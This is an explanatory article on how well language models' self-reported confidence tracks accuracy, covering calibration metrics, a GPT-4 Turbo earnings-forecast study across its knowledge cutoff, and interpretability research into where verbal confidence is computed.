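# Miscalibrated self-reported confidence in language models: sentence length, knowledge cutoffs and the use of confidence as a proxy for accuracy

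## What a confidence score is and how it is judged

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give a number for how confident it is in an answer. When nobody yet knows the right answer, as with a forecast, it is tempting to use that number in place of measured accuracy. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined the confidence scores that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, gave with 7,114 forecasts of company earnings, and found that they partly tracked features associated with smaller errors. The scores also rose slightly with the length of the sentences the model had picked out as most informative, which had no detectable relation to error. They did not fall for forecasts made after the end of the model's training data, even though errors grew.

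### Three things that go by the name of confidence

A single arithmetic question illustrates the differences. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on problems such as 952 − 55. The model correctly answered 897. A confidence score is meant to express how sure the model was of that answer.

The direct way to find out is to ask the model for a number, and in the example it writes "61%". The model generates this text as it generated the 897, one token at a time (tokens are the word fragments and digit groups that a model reads and writes). Nothing in the procedure ensures that 61% matches how often such answers are right.

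The model can also reply with a hedge, here "medium". Researchers have to turn a hedge into a number before they can compare it with accuracy. Lin and colleagues used five labels, each covering a fifth of the scale, and converted each to its midpoint, so "medium" became 50%. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, offered models a list of phrases from "almost certain" to "almost no chance" and took each phrase's value from a survey of 123 people. As an alternative, they set each phrase's value to the model's accuracy when it used that phrase on a separate batch of questions. Numbers and hedges are both self-reported confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence.

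Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can measure its confidence without asking the model to state it. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and researchers can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. For example, if the answer 897 consisted of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product would be 0.36. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, here 0.6. Another version shows the model its finished answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls this P(True). Many commercial services hide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues instead drew ten answers to the same question and counted how many agreed.

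Lin and colleagues point out that a token probability depends on wording as well as on the model's confidence in a claim. If a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may get a low probability even when the model is nearly certain of the claim. Multiple-choice questions with lettered options mostly avoid this problem because the whole answer is a single letter.

### Calibration and discrimination

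A score is calibrated when the answers given at 70% turn out right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. With *c* for the confidence attached to an answer, the condition is

$$\Pr(\text{answer is right} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

No finite test can check every value of *p*. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

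$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *n<sub>b</sub>* the number in bin *b*, acc*<sub>b</sub>* the share of those that are right and conf*<sub>b</sub>* their mean confidence. A perfect score is zero. Comparing values across papers is risky because conventions differ. Ten bins of equal width are common, but Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each of ten bins, and Tian and colleagues describe an average of squared gaps.

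Discrimination is the ability of a score to place right answers above wrong ones, whatever its level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold for acceptance comes down. The area under it has a simpler reading: pick one right and one wrong answer at random, and it is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. (The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is a different quantity, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered.)

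The two properties come apart easily. Take ten invented answers, five of them right, and two scores.

| Answer | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 99% | 50% |
| 2 | right | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | right | 97% | 50% |
| 4 | right | 96% | 50% |
| 5 | wrong | 95% | 50% |
| 6 | right | 94% | 50% |
| 7 | wrong | 93% | 50% |
| 8 | wrong | 92% | 50% |
| 9 | wrong | 91% | 50% |
| 10 | wrong | 90% | 50% |

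Score A ranks the right answer above the wrong one in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, all except answer 6 against answer 5, so its AUROC is 0.96. But all ten values fall in the top bin, where mean confidence is 94.5% and accuracy is 50%, so the ECE is 0.445. Anyone who read "93%" as a 93% chance of being right would be badly misled, but rechecking the four answers with the lowest A scores would catch four of the five errors.

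Score B is always 50% and half the answers are right, so it is right on average and its ECE is zero. Every pair ties, so its AUROC is 0.5 and it doesn't help in choosing which answers to recheck. Tian and colleagues mention the same case, a system that guesses at random between two options, always reports 50% and has a perfect ECE.

Some papers report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which reflects both properties at once. Lower is better, so B, at 0.25, scores better than A, at 0.43. A is still more useful for finding errors. It needs only a change of scale, whereas B is constant and no rescaling can make it rank answers.

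B has another weakness that its ECE does not show. If answers 1 to 5 concern events before some date and answers 6 to 10 concern events after it, accuracy is 80% in the first group and 20% in the second. B's confidence is 50% in both, which is 30 points too low for the first group and 30 points too high for the second. B therefore lacks conditional calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy within each such subgroup.

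All of these measures require each answer to be marked right or wrong. A forecast of earnings per share misses by some amount, so someone must set how large an error still counts as right. Without that tolerance, readers can check only whether confidence is lower where errors are larger.

### Cutoffs and cues

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Li and colleagues give 30 April 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4 Turbo. Studies that span a cutoff must account for look-ahead bias, which inflates performance on past events because their outcomes were in the training data. For example, the training data of a model asked in 2024 to "forecast" a well-known company's 2021 profits may contain the result many times. Li and colleagues also describe a subtler "time-traveler's advantage", in which the phrasing of an old press release may reveal what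 followed, and the model may apply methods of analysis that people developed only later. The loss of such advantages may explain part of any rise in error after a cutoff.

A cue is an observable feature of the input, answer or prompt that confidence may track. It is valid if it correlates with accuracy in the cases at hand, and invalid otherwise. Multiplication became harder for GPT-3 as the numbers gained digits, so digit count is a valid cue for those problems. In the earnings forecasts, the readability of the chosen sentences was a valid cue, but their length was not. A valid cue can still mislead in a single case. Lin and colleagues concede that their training method could lead to low confidence in 10 × 10 = 100 because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

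A more serious failure arises when some cause of error has no cue attached. Let *x* stand for what is visible, say how clearly a company has written its press release, and let *z* be 0 for cases before the cutoff and 1 for cases after it. Suppose that

$$\text{accuracy} = g(x) - d \cdot z$$

where *g*(*x*) is the accuracy that goes with the visible features and *d* is the loss from stale knowledge. A score equal to *g*(*x*) makes full use of the visible features, and before the cutoff it is perfectly calibrated. After the cutoff it is too high by *d* in every case. If clear releases have an accuracy of 80% and murky ones 60%, and *d* is 10 points, the true figures drop to 70% and 50% while the score still reads 80% and 60%. Clear releases still rank above murky ones, so a researcher who checked only whether confidence goes with accuracy would find that it does, in both periods.

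The date is visible too, since press releases carry one, but it can serve as a cue only if the model connects it with its own knowledge cutoff and lowers its stated confidence accordingly.

### Early history, 2022–2023

The early studies used models that are now several generations old, so their numbers are of historical interest. In May 2022 Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction answers, each labelled with the model's accuracy on that type of problem. The percentages it then gave were moderately calibrated even on unfamiliar types of question. Two months later Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, reported that large models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to lettered answer options. Models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, looked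 miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted a single scaling factor, the temperature. In 2023 Tian and colleagues tested such assistants and found that their stated confidence was typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated answers. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for the estimates from repeated answers. Both errors were much larger on questions built around common misconceptions, at 0.350 and 0.445. Within weeks, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported that stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and well above accuracy. Better prompts could reduce the calibration error considerably, but telling right answers from wrong ones remained difficult.

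### How the measurement shapes the result

Studies that compare stated confidence with token probabilities have reached different conclusions about which is better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the way token probability is measured can by itself determine the result. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. For each answer, they kept the text, the stated confidence and the grade (right or wrong) fixed, and varied how they measured the token probability.

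One reading placed each answer after the bare question and the word "Answer:". The other placed it after the full prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a short guess and a probability. The mean token score for the same answers was 0.149 in the first reading and 0.732 in the second. The order of the answers also changed, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both comparisons, so on average it ranked answers better than the token score from the first reading and worse than the one from the second. In 8 of the 20 combinations, which of the two scores ranked answers better changed between readings by more than sampling noise could explain.

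Most of the shift came from the instruction to give only a brief guess. In a further test, that instruction, with no mention of confidence, raised the mean token score from 0.185 to 0.562. This is probably because, as Lin and colleagues had noted, a bare question can also be answered in full sentences or other phrasings, which take probability away from the short answer.

Calibration results also depended on how hard the questions were. The bare reading gave scores below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, and the full prompt gave scores above accuracy in all 20. The higher scores were usually closer to accuracy when models got more than half the questions right, but never when they got fewer than half right. In every combination, a correction did worse on one prompt's scores if it was fitted under the other prompt instead of the same one.

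Self-reported confidence has a similar problem, because it depends on whose answer the model is rating. Kim and Kang placed ready-made answers in the model's reply and let it write only the probability. Models gave their own wrong answers 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions, although they had no information about who had written each answer. Kadavath and colleagues had noted that a model in their setup also could not tell its own text from text supplied by someone else. The extra confidence may therefore reflect agreement with an answer's content more than recognition of who wrote it.

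An answer's spelling affected confidence more than its correctness did. The reference answer got on average only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong one, while on the trivia questions, switching between two accepted forms of a correct answer changed confidence by 11.4 points. When the correct answer was in its less usual form, the wrong answer got 1.9 points more confidence.

Kim and Kang conclude from this that, in any comparison, the stated confidence, the token score and the verdict must all refer to the same answer by the same model, and that the report should give the exact prompt behind each score. Their evidence comes from short English questions and open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They tested no closed commercial models, so the size of these effects in a system like GPT-4 Turbo is unknown.

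## The earnings-forecast study behind the finding

Listed companies publish their results in a press release each quarter, and brokerage analysts use it to update their forecasts of future earnings. Li and colleagues gave such releases to GPT-4 Turbo to see how well it could do the same. In a December 2024 version of the study, they concluded that its forecasts were significantly less accurate than the analysts'. Confidence was a smaller part of the work, and the results differ between that version and one from October 2025. The figures below come from the later version unless otherwise stated.

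The study covers 7,114 press releases from 1,000 companies over eight quarters, four on each side of the 30 April 2023 cutoff. For each release, the model was asked for the three most informative sentences, three financial metrics, a forecast of earnings one year ahead, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The mean confidence score was 0.685 and the median was 0.700.

### The same cues against error and confidence

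Li and colleagues ran regressions to estimate how forecast error varied with features of each case, and did the same for confidence. If confidence responds in the right direction to a feature that predicts error, that feature's coefficients in the two regressions have opposite signs. The t-statistic in the table is a coefficient divided by its standard error. If there were no true association, a value beyond about ±2 would occur roughly one time in twenty.

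| Cue | Forecast error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readability of the chosen sentences | lower | higher |
| Metric overlap | −0.015 | +0.015 |
| Total length of the press release | lower | higher |
| Log length of the chosen sentences | no detectable relation | +0.004 (t = 2.11) |
| Release dated after the cutoff | +0.010 (t = 3.10) | +0.001 (t = 0.37) |

Li and colleagues computed metric overlap from the metrics the model selected. The first three cues and the tone of the text are related to the confidence score as they should be. To that extent, the score carries real information about accuracy. Li and colleagues cite Chen, Didisheim and Somoza as agreeing with their account of the model's confidence.

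The rows for sentence length and the cutoff are the exceptions. Sentence length here refers to sentences that the company wrote and the model only picked out, so the result doesn't show whether a model is more confident when it writes a longer answer. The result also doesn't apply to a document's total length. Longer press releases went with both higher confidence and smaller errors, so total length is a valid cue in this sample.

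### How much sentence length matters

The length effect is tiny. Because the regression uses the logarithm of length, doubling the length of the chosen sentences adds 0.004 × ln 2, or about 0.003, to a score that averages 0.685. A one-standard-deviation increase in metric overlap adds about 0.013. The sentences would have to become roughly 25 times as long for length to add as much.

If GPT-4 Turbo gave its scores in steps of 0.05, a pattern that Xiong and colleagues observed, a rise of 0.003 in the average would mean that about one forecast in 18 moved up a single step, say from 0.70 to 0.75, and the rest stayed the same, which nobody reading individual scores would notice.

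The evidence that the effect exists is moderate. A t-statistic of 2.11 corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 0.0003 to 0.008, which barely excludes zero. A single cue with no true relation to confidence would produce a t-statistic that large in either direction about 3.5% of the time. If a regression included five such cues and they were independent, the chance of at least one t-statistic that large would be about 16%.

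Length may also not be an invalid cue, since failing to detect a relation with error is weaker than showing that there is none. Suppose longer sentences did reduce error, by 0.004 for each unit of log length. For metric overlap, 0.015 less error went with 0.015 more confidence, and at that rate the reduction would fully justify the observed rise in confidence with length. But if the estimate for length is about as noisy as the one for the cutoff, whose standard error is about 0.003, a regression on this sample would usually miss a reduction of that size.

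Nobody varied sentence length while holding content fixed. Companies with more to report may write longer sentences, for example, and the model may respond to the content rather than to the length. A causal claim would require lengthening the same sentences without adding information, then asking the model again for its forecast and confidence score.

The sentence-length result is suggestive, but the effect on GPT-4 Turbo is small. On these numbers, correcting for sentence length would barely change any score.

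### How far confidence should have fallen after the cutoff

The cutoff result matters more in practice, but the finding that confidence did not fall is informative only with an estimate of how far it should have fallen. Based on metric overlap, confidence should fall by roughly one unit for each unit of added error. Error rose by 0.010 after the cutoff, so confidence should have dropped by about 0.01, from 0.685 to 0.675.

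A drop of 0.01 is small. If the model scores in steps of 0.05, it would have to lower its score by one step in about one forecast out of five. The sample is still large enough to detect such a drop. The coefficient of 0.001, with a t-statistic of 0.37, implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.004 to 0.006 for the change in confidence, and a drop of 0.01 lies well outside it. Rounding in the published figures could move the lower end to about −0.006, which still excludes a drop of that size.

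However, the increase in error is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.004 to 0.016. At the bottom of that range, the expected fall in confidence would be only about 0.004, and the data can hardly rule out a fall that small.

The exchange rate between error and confidence is rough, because the two are on different scales and the rate may differ from cue to cue. The calculation does establish the order of magnitude, though. Even a model that adjusted properly for its cutoff would have lowered its average confidence score by only a point or so out of 100.

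### What the rise in error consists of

The mean error rose from 0.071 before the cutoff to 0.081 after it, while the median barely changed, from 0.025 to 0.024. The typical forecast was about as good as before, and the mean rose because the large errors became larger or more common. For example, the mean would have risen by the same 0.010 if 5% of forecasts had each missed by an extra 0.2 and the rest had stayed the same.

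Whether confidence should fall in such a case depends on what the score means, which the prompt did not define. A confidence of 0.7 in a forecast of $4.20 a share might mean a 70% chance of being within a cent, of being within 10%, or of getting the direction of change right. Without a definition, nobody can compute the model's calibration from these scores.

An analyst could choose a tolerance for error afterwards, but the conclusion about calibration would depend on the choice. With a tolerance of 0.025, the median error before the cutoff, about half of the forecasts before the cutoff would count as right, and slightly more than half of those after it. Average confidence of 0.685 would then be almost 20 points too high in both periods, but the model would have been correct not to lower it at the cutoff. At some wider tolerance, the share of right forecasts would match average confidence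 exactly. A tolerance wide enough to fail only the very large errors might show a drop in accuracy after the cutoff that was not reflected in the confidence scores.

The mean error is the relevant figure for someone worried about large losses from an occasional terrible forecast, and its rise could not be detected from the model's reported confidence. This matters little to someone who wants to know whether a typical forecast is close, because the typical error rose little.

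The gap between the model's error and that of human analysts also grew after the cutoff, but by less than the model's own error did. The analysts, who have no knowledge cutoff, must therefore have done worse as well. Part of the increase in the model's error probably arose because earnings were harder for everybody to predict in that period.

This mainly weakens the claim that GPT-4 Turbo did not adjust its confidence for its stale knowledge. Only the part of the increase in error that the cutoff caused counts towards that claim, so the expected fall in confidence is smaller. The cause hardly matters to the claim that confidence is a poor proxy for accuracy across the two periods, because average error was higher in the second period and the average confidence score did not reflect it.

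### What the cutoff separates

Because the forecasts were for one year ahead, many of the outcomes for releases in the "before" group were missing from the training data, like those in the "after" group. For example, a company that reported in November 2022 would not announce the next year's results until about November 2023, six months after the knowledge cutoff.

The two groups still differ in what the training data could contain about the circumstances of each release. For the November 2022 release, the data could include several months of later news about the company and the economy. For a release from November 2023, the data should include no later news, and the model's general information about the business would also be half a year old. This handicaps the model less than losing access to the answers would, so it gives less reason to expect a sharp drop in confidence at the cutoff date.

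The cutoff date also depends on which version of GPT-4 Turbo answered. OpenAI released several fixed versions under that name, and Li and colleagues do not say which one they used. The first, gpt-4-1106-preview, launched with knowledge of world events up to April 2023, which matches the cutoff in the study. But Microsoft's *gpt-4* page for its cloud service gives December 2023 as the training-data cutoff for a later version, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09. On OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page, the plain name "gpt-4-turbo" refers to this later version.

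If the researchers used the later snapshot, its training period included releases from May to December 2023, about two-thirds of the year that the study counts as "after". The comparison would then be largely between two groups of releases from before the real cutoff. The stated date makes the first snapshot more likely. A model name and the dates of the requests would show which one they used.

Documented cutoffs can be unreliable. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *The latest GPT 4 preview doesn't seem to be updated to Dec 2023*, a user reported finding no general knowledge from December 2023 in a preview version whose documentation gave that month as its cutoff. The model gave December 2023 as its last update but had no record of the television host Bob Barker's death that August. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one user and a model can miss an event that its training data rarely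 mention. But a model's knowledge probably declines gradually over the months before its cutoff, since people keep writing about events long after they happen. A regression that treats 30 April 2023 as a sharp cutoff will obscure any gradual change in the model's knowledge.

### The December 2024 version

According to some descriptions of the study, confidence rose after the cutoff rather than merely failing to fall. This stronger claim comes from the December 2024 version, which used a somewhat different sample and asked for a different forecast.

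| | December 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases | 6,848 | 7,114 |
| Earnings to forecast | next quarter | one year ahead |
| Confidence after the cutoff | elevated in the fourth quarter after it | no detectable change |
| Longer chosen sentences | lower accuracy | no detectable relation to error |
| Metric overlap and confidence | no link | higher overlap, higher confidence |

The claim that confidence rises after the cutoff therefore rests on one of the four quarters in the 2024 version. The 2025 version supports only the claim that confidence does not fall. Anyone who cites the study for the rise should say which version they mean, because the later results do not repeat it.

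The two versions use different tasks, so the later one does not simply supersede the earlier one. Next-quarter forecasts are a cleaner test of the cutoff. The company that reported in November 2022 would publish its next quarterly results around February 2023, so the model's training data could contain the outcome, which was not possible for releases after April 2023. If confidence was elevated late in that period, when the model had neither the outcome nor recent news, that would be a more serious failure than anything in the 2025 figures.

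But a rise in a single quarter could have other explanations. The fourth quarter after the cutoff ran from about February to April 2024, when companies whose financial year follows the calendar publish their full-year results. Those releases may be longer than others, and in the 2025 version longer releases went with higher confidence. Comparing early 2024 with early 2023, which had the same reporting season, instead of with the whole preceding year would check for this. The rise could also be due to chance, since it could have appeared in any of four quarters.

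The earlier version's result on sentence length is less favourable to the model in one respect. Longer sentences went with lower accuracy in that version, so any tendency to become more confident with length would have pushed the score in the wrong direction. In the later version, such a tendency only adds noise. The change in the overlap result also matters, because the rate of exchange used above is based on overlap. Overlap had no link with confidence in the 2024 version, so it could not have been used to set that rate.

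Some differences are to be expected when the forecast horizon moves from a quarter to a year. Still, a cue that is related to confidence in only one version is a poor basis for general claims about what influences GPT-4 Turbo's reported confidence. A narrower result holds in both versions, as Li and colleagues did not find that confidence fell after the cutoff in either.

### Confidence as one point in seven

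Li and colleagues do not recommend relying on the confidence score alone. In the 2025 version, they combine it with other indicators into a seven-point reliability score, to which confidence contributes one point. Forecasts at the bottom of the scale had an average error of about 0.13, and those at the top about 0.03. That gap is far larger than the 0.010 difference between the periods before and after the cutoff, so the combined score appears to sort forecasts usefully.

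It is unclear how much of this is due to confidence, since the other six points might account for all of it. Confidence varies with readability, tone and metric overlap, so where the score already counts those features, the confidence point may largely count them again. It might still add something if the model detects signs of difficulty in a press release that the other indicators miss.

To find out, one could take forecasts that agree on the other six points and compare the errors of those that earn the confidence point with the errors of those that don't. If the errors are the same, a user could drop the confidence question from the prompt without losing anything. The comparison would be most convincing if it used forecasts that weren't used to design the score and was made separately for releases before and after the cutoff.

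## How a model arrives at the number it reports

Whether a confidence score adds anything to other indicators depends on what goes into it. OpenAI does not give outsiders access to GPT-4 Turbo's internals, so the evidence comes from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and from smaller open models that researchers can inspect.

### One token after another

*Out of the Black Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026) asked GPT-4o whether individual financial news articles were good (A) or bad (B) for the company's share price in the short term. The model had to reply with the letter, a vertical bar and a confidence score from 0 to 1, as in "A|0.7".

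After processing the instructions and the article, the model might give A a probability of 0.55 and B a probability of 0.45. A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks one token, typically at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it picks A, the system adds A to the text, and the model processes the longer text to produce the bar, and then again to produce the number. By that point the text contains the letter A but no record of the 0.55, so it would look the same if A's probability had been 0.99.

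With *P* for the prompt and *S* for the score, the chance of any given score over many runs is

$$p(S \mid P) = p(A \mid P)\,p(S \mid A, P) + p(B \mid P)\,p(S \mid B, P)$$

If GPT-4o tends to write higher numbers after one letter than after the other, the score depends partly on which letter it happens to sample. Chen and colleagues' version of token-probability confidence avoids this because it uses only the letter probabilities. It measures how far *p*(*A* | *P*) is from one half, so it ranges from 0 when both letters are equally likely to 0.5 when the model is certain of one.

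The information behind the 0.55 may still affect the reported number through the model's internal values, called activations. The model computes activations at every token, and later steps can draw on earlier ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses them when it writes its confidence.

### The same article with two different answers

To test whether the letter itself affects the score, Chen and colleagues ran each of 500 articles 100 times. They picked articles for which the probability of A was between 0.4 and 0.6, so GPT-4o answered A in some runs and B in others. Because chance decided the letter, comparing the scores from A runs and B runs of the same article is close to a randomised experiment. The earnings study had no such experiment for sentence length.

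Stated confidence was on average 0.0337 higher after A than after B (standard error 0.0038). This difference is about a third of the standard deviation of stated confidence in the full sample (0.106).

Answers of A got higher confidence scores than answers of B, even when B was the likelier letter. The difference was 0.0432 for articles where A was likelier and 0.0216 for articles where B was. Some difference would be reasonable, since a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 should be more confident after answering A than after answering B. But if the effect of the letter is the same in both groups, it comes to about 0.032, and answering with the likelier letter adds only about 0.011.

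The letter A always meant good news in this prompt, so the model may favour either the letter or positive answers. Swapping the labels would show which it favours. The test also covers only near-ties, but for most articles GPT-4o's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so repeated runs would nearly always produce the same letter.

### Scores that cluster at 0.8

More than 35% of GPT-4o's confidence scores were exactly 0.8. Nearly all the others also had a single decimal place, although the prompt did not include an instruction to round. Chen and colleagues think this reflects regularities in the training text, and they point to a similar pattern in its random numbers. When they asked GPT-4o for one between 1 and 10, it assigned 7 a probability of 81%.

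Stated confidence and token-probability confidence ranked GPT-4o's answers in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Their ordinary correlation, which also depends on the spacing between values, was only 0.38.

Chen and colleagues then tested both scores as filters for a trading strategy that bought shares after good overnight news and bet against shares after bad news, holding each position from the market's opening to its close. The sample ran from October 2023 to December 2024, after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. Each month, they set each score's threshold to the value that had worked best over the previous three months.

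| News used for trading | Mean annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All news | 39.56% | 9.34% | 4.24 |
| High token-probability confidence | 49.62% | 9.63% | 5.15 |
| Low token-probability confidence | −9.80% | 25.19% | −0.39 |
| High stated confidence | 40.83% | 11.01% | 3.71 |
| Low stated confidence | −3.55% | 32.83% | −0.11 |

The rise from 4.24 to 5.15 is statistically significant (t = 2.84). The paper's introduction also calls the fall to 3.71 significant, but it is not (t = −1.28). So sorting by stated confidence did not help, but there is no good evidence that it hurt.

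Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering by stated confidence amounted to discarding news at random. If so, the discarded trades should have earned about 40% a year like the rest, but they lost 3.55%. The difference could be chance, because 15 months of such volatile returns give the mean a standard error of roughly 30 percentage points. The threshold for stated confidence also removed only about 5% of the news, compared with 18% for token probabilities, and there were few places to set it because a third of the scores were 0.8. Stated confidence was a poor filter here, but the rank correlation suggests that it contained some of the same information as token probabilities.

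The earnings study is similar in several ways to the one by Chen and colleagues. In both, an OpenAI model read financial text and rated its confidence in its own prediction, and the rating was related to something relevant. GPT-4o's rating also varied with something that should not have mattered, as GPT-4 Turbo's may have done with sentence length. But GPT-4o chose between two letters, whereas GPT-4 Turbo forecast an amount in dollars. Chen and colleagues did not test sentence length, and they used token probabilities for their comparison across the knowledge cutoff. Their results support the general claim that stated confidence can be biased, but are not direct evidence for or against the two findings from the earnings forecasts.

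### When the model forms its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied the internal workings of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and a request for a confidence rating that ended in a colon. If the model computes its confidence only on request, the computation should happen at the colon. If it computes its confidence while finishing the answer, the result should already be present at the line break, before the model has processed the request.

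Researchers found information about the model's confidence at the line break. They compared activations from high-confidence and low-confidence answers to find a direction they could add to or subtract from the model's activations, a technique called steering. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the network. Steering at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the information moves from the line break to the colon. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

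To test whether the line break only held the content of the answer, Kumaran and colleagues also swapped activations between questions. When they put the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence case, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence cases did not have this effect.

In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues used a shorter prompt and blocked the colon's access to earlier parts of the text. Blocking access to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control condition. Blocking access to the line break changed only about 21%, and had no effect with the original, longer prompt. Kumaran and colleagues think that the information can also travel through the many tokens in between. They describe retrieval from the line break as the main route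 to the stated score, but not the only one.

The stored assessment contains more information than the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's probability together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the point where the model chooses its first answer token had no effect on confidence. The 10% is close to the 14% implied by the correlation of 0.38 in Chen and colleagues' data for GPT-4o.

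Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, so they contain some information about correctness. The line break also played a special role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. But disrupting the line break alone had little visible effect in Magistral, because the same information was present elsewhere in its written reasoning. The main experiments had the model answer without reasoning first, so they are a better guide to short answers than to long ones.

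### What pushes the number up

A stored assessment does not explain why stated confidence is usually too high. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in two models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one, changing nothing else in the prompt, and measured how strongly the model favoured high ratings such as 80 and 90 over low ones such as 10 and 20.

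They concentrated on cases in which the model's preference for high ratings was much stronger for its own wrong answer than for the right one. They then traced the difference to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. Most of the components were the same across three sets of questions.

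Zhao and colleagues conclude from further tests with substituted answers that these components raise confidence largely regardless of whether the answer is correct. However, the cases used to find the components are unusual because the model preferred its own wrong answer to the correct one in all of them. Weakening the components on every question in a set, whether the model answered correctly or not, gives better evidence of a general effect. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, this reduced Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.020 and Qwen's from 0.492 to 0.111. On the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, the best reductions were only 57% and 33%.

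A very low ECE can hide a loss of discrimination, as with the constant 50% score in the invented example. This seems to have happened to Llama. At a moderate strength, the intervention gave an ECE of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146. The strength that lowered ECE to 0.020 raised the Brier score to 0.161. Since the Brier score got worse while calibration improved, the ratings separated right from wrong answers less well. A model that rated every answer at 20%, with 20% of them right, would have a Brier score of 0.160.

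Another experiment suggests that models express certainty by default. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles about an object hidden in one of three boxes. Some puzzles ruled out two boxes, which settles where the object is, while others ruled out only one. When only one box was ruled out, Qwen wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time if it had to complete a sentence with a word such as "is" or "might", 27% if it could reply "I don't know", and 80% if it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

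In Qwen, a small group of features (recurring patterns of activation) produced expressions of doubt. On puzzles where Qwen had correctly expressed doubt, suppressing 20 of these features cut the share of replies expressing doubt from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 features most specific to certainty did not reduce certainty.

Strengthening the doubt features corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know", but it corrected only 1 of 241 errors in the numerical ratings. On those rating errors, Qwen gave a rating of 5 an average probability of 95%, too high for the added doubt to change the rating. Evidence about how a model hedges in words may therefore be a poor predictor of the numbers it reports.

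These results come from one small model with its reasoning mode turned off. The rating prompt may also have exaggerated the problem, because a confidence rating of 5 could reflect certainty that the puzzle cannot be solved.

### Whether the number follows what the model has computed about correctness

An overconfident model might lack internal information about its errors, or it might have that information but not use it when writing the number. For small models, there is good evidence that some of this information goes unused. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B a thousand trivia questions. The model gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. A score based on the spread of its token probabilities reached 0.701, and a probe, a simple statistical model fitted to the activations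 to predict correctness, reached 0.805.

Miao and Ungar (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They treated a model's activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and fitted two probes, one to predict how often the model would solve a problem and the other to predict its stated confidence. Each probe defines a direction in that space. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 would mean they were the same and 0 would mean they were at right angles.

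Two random directions in a space this large are usually close to perpendicular, so the low figure means the two signals are about as separate as chance would make them. To check for other overlap, Miao and Ungar removed ten directions that predicted accuracy. The probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power.

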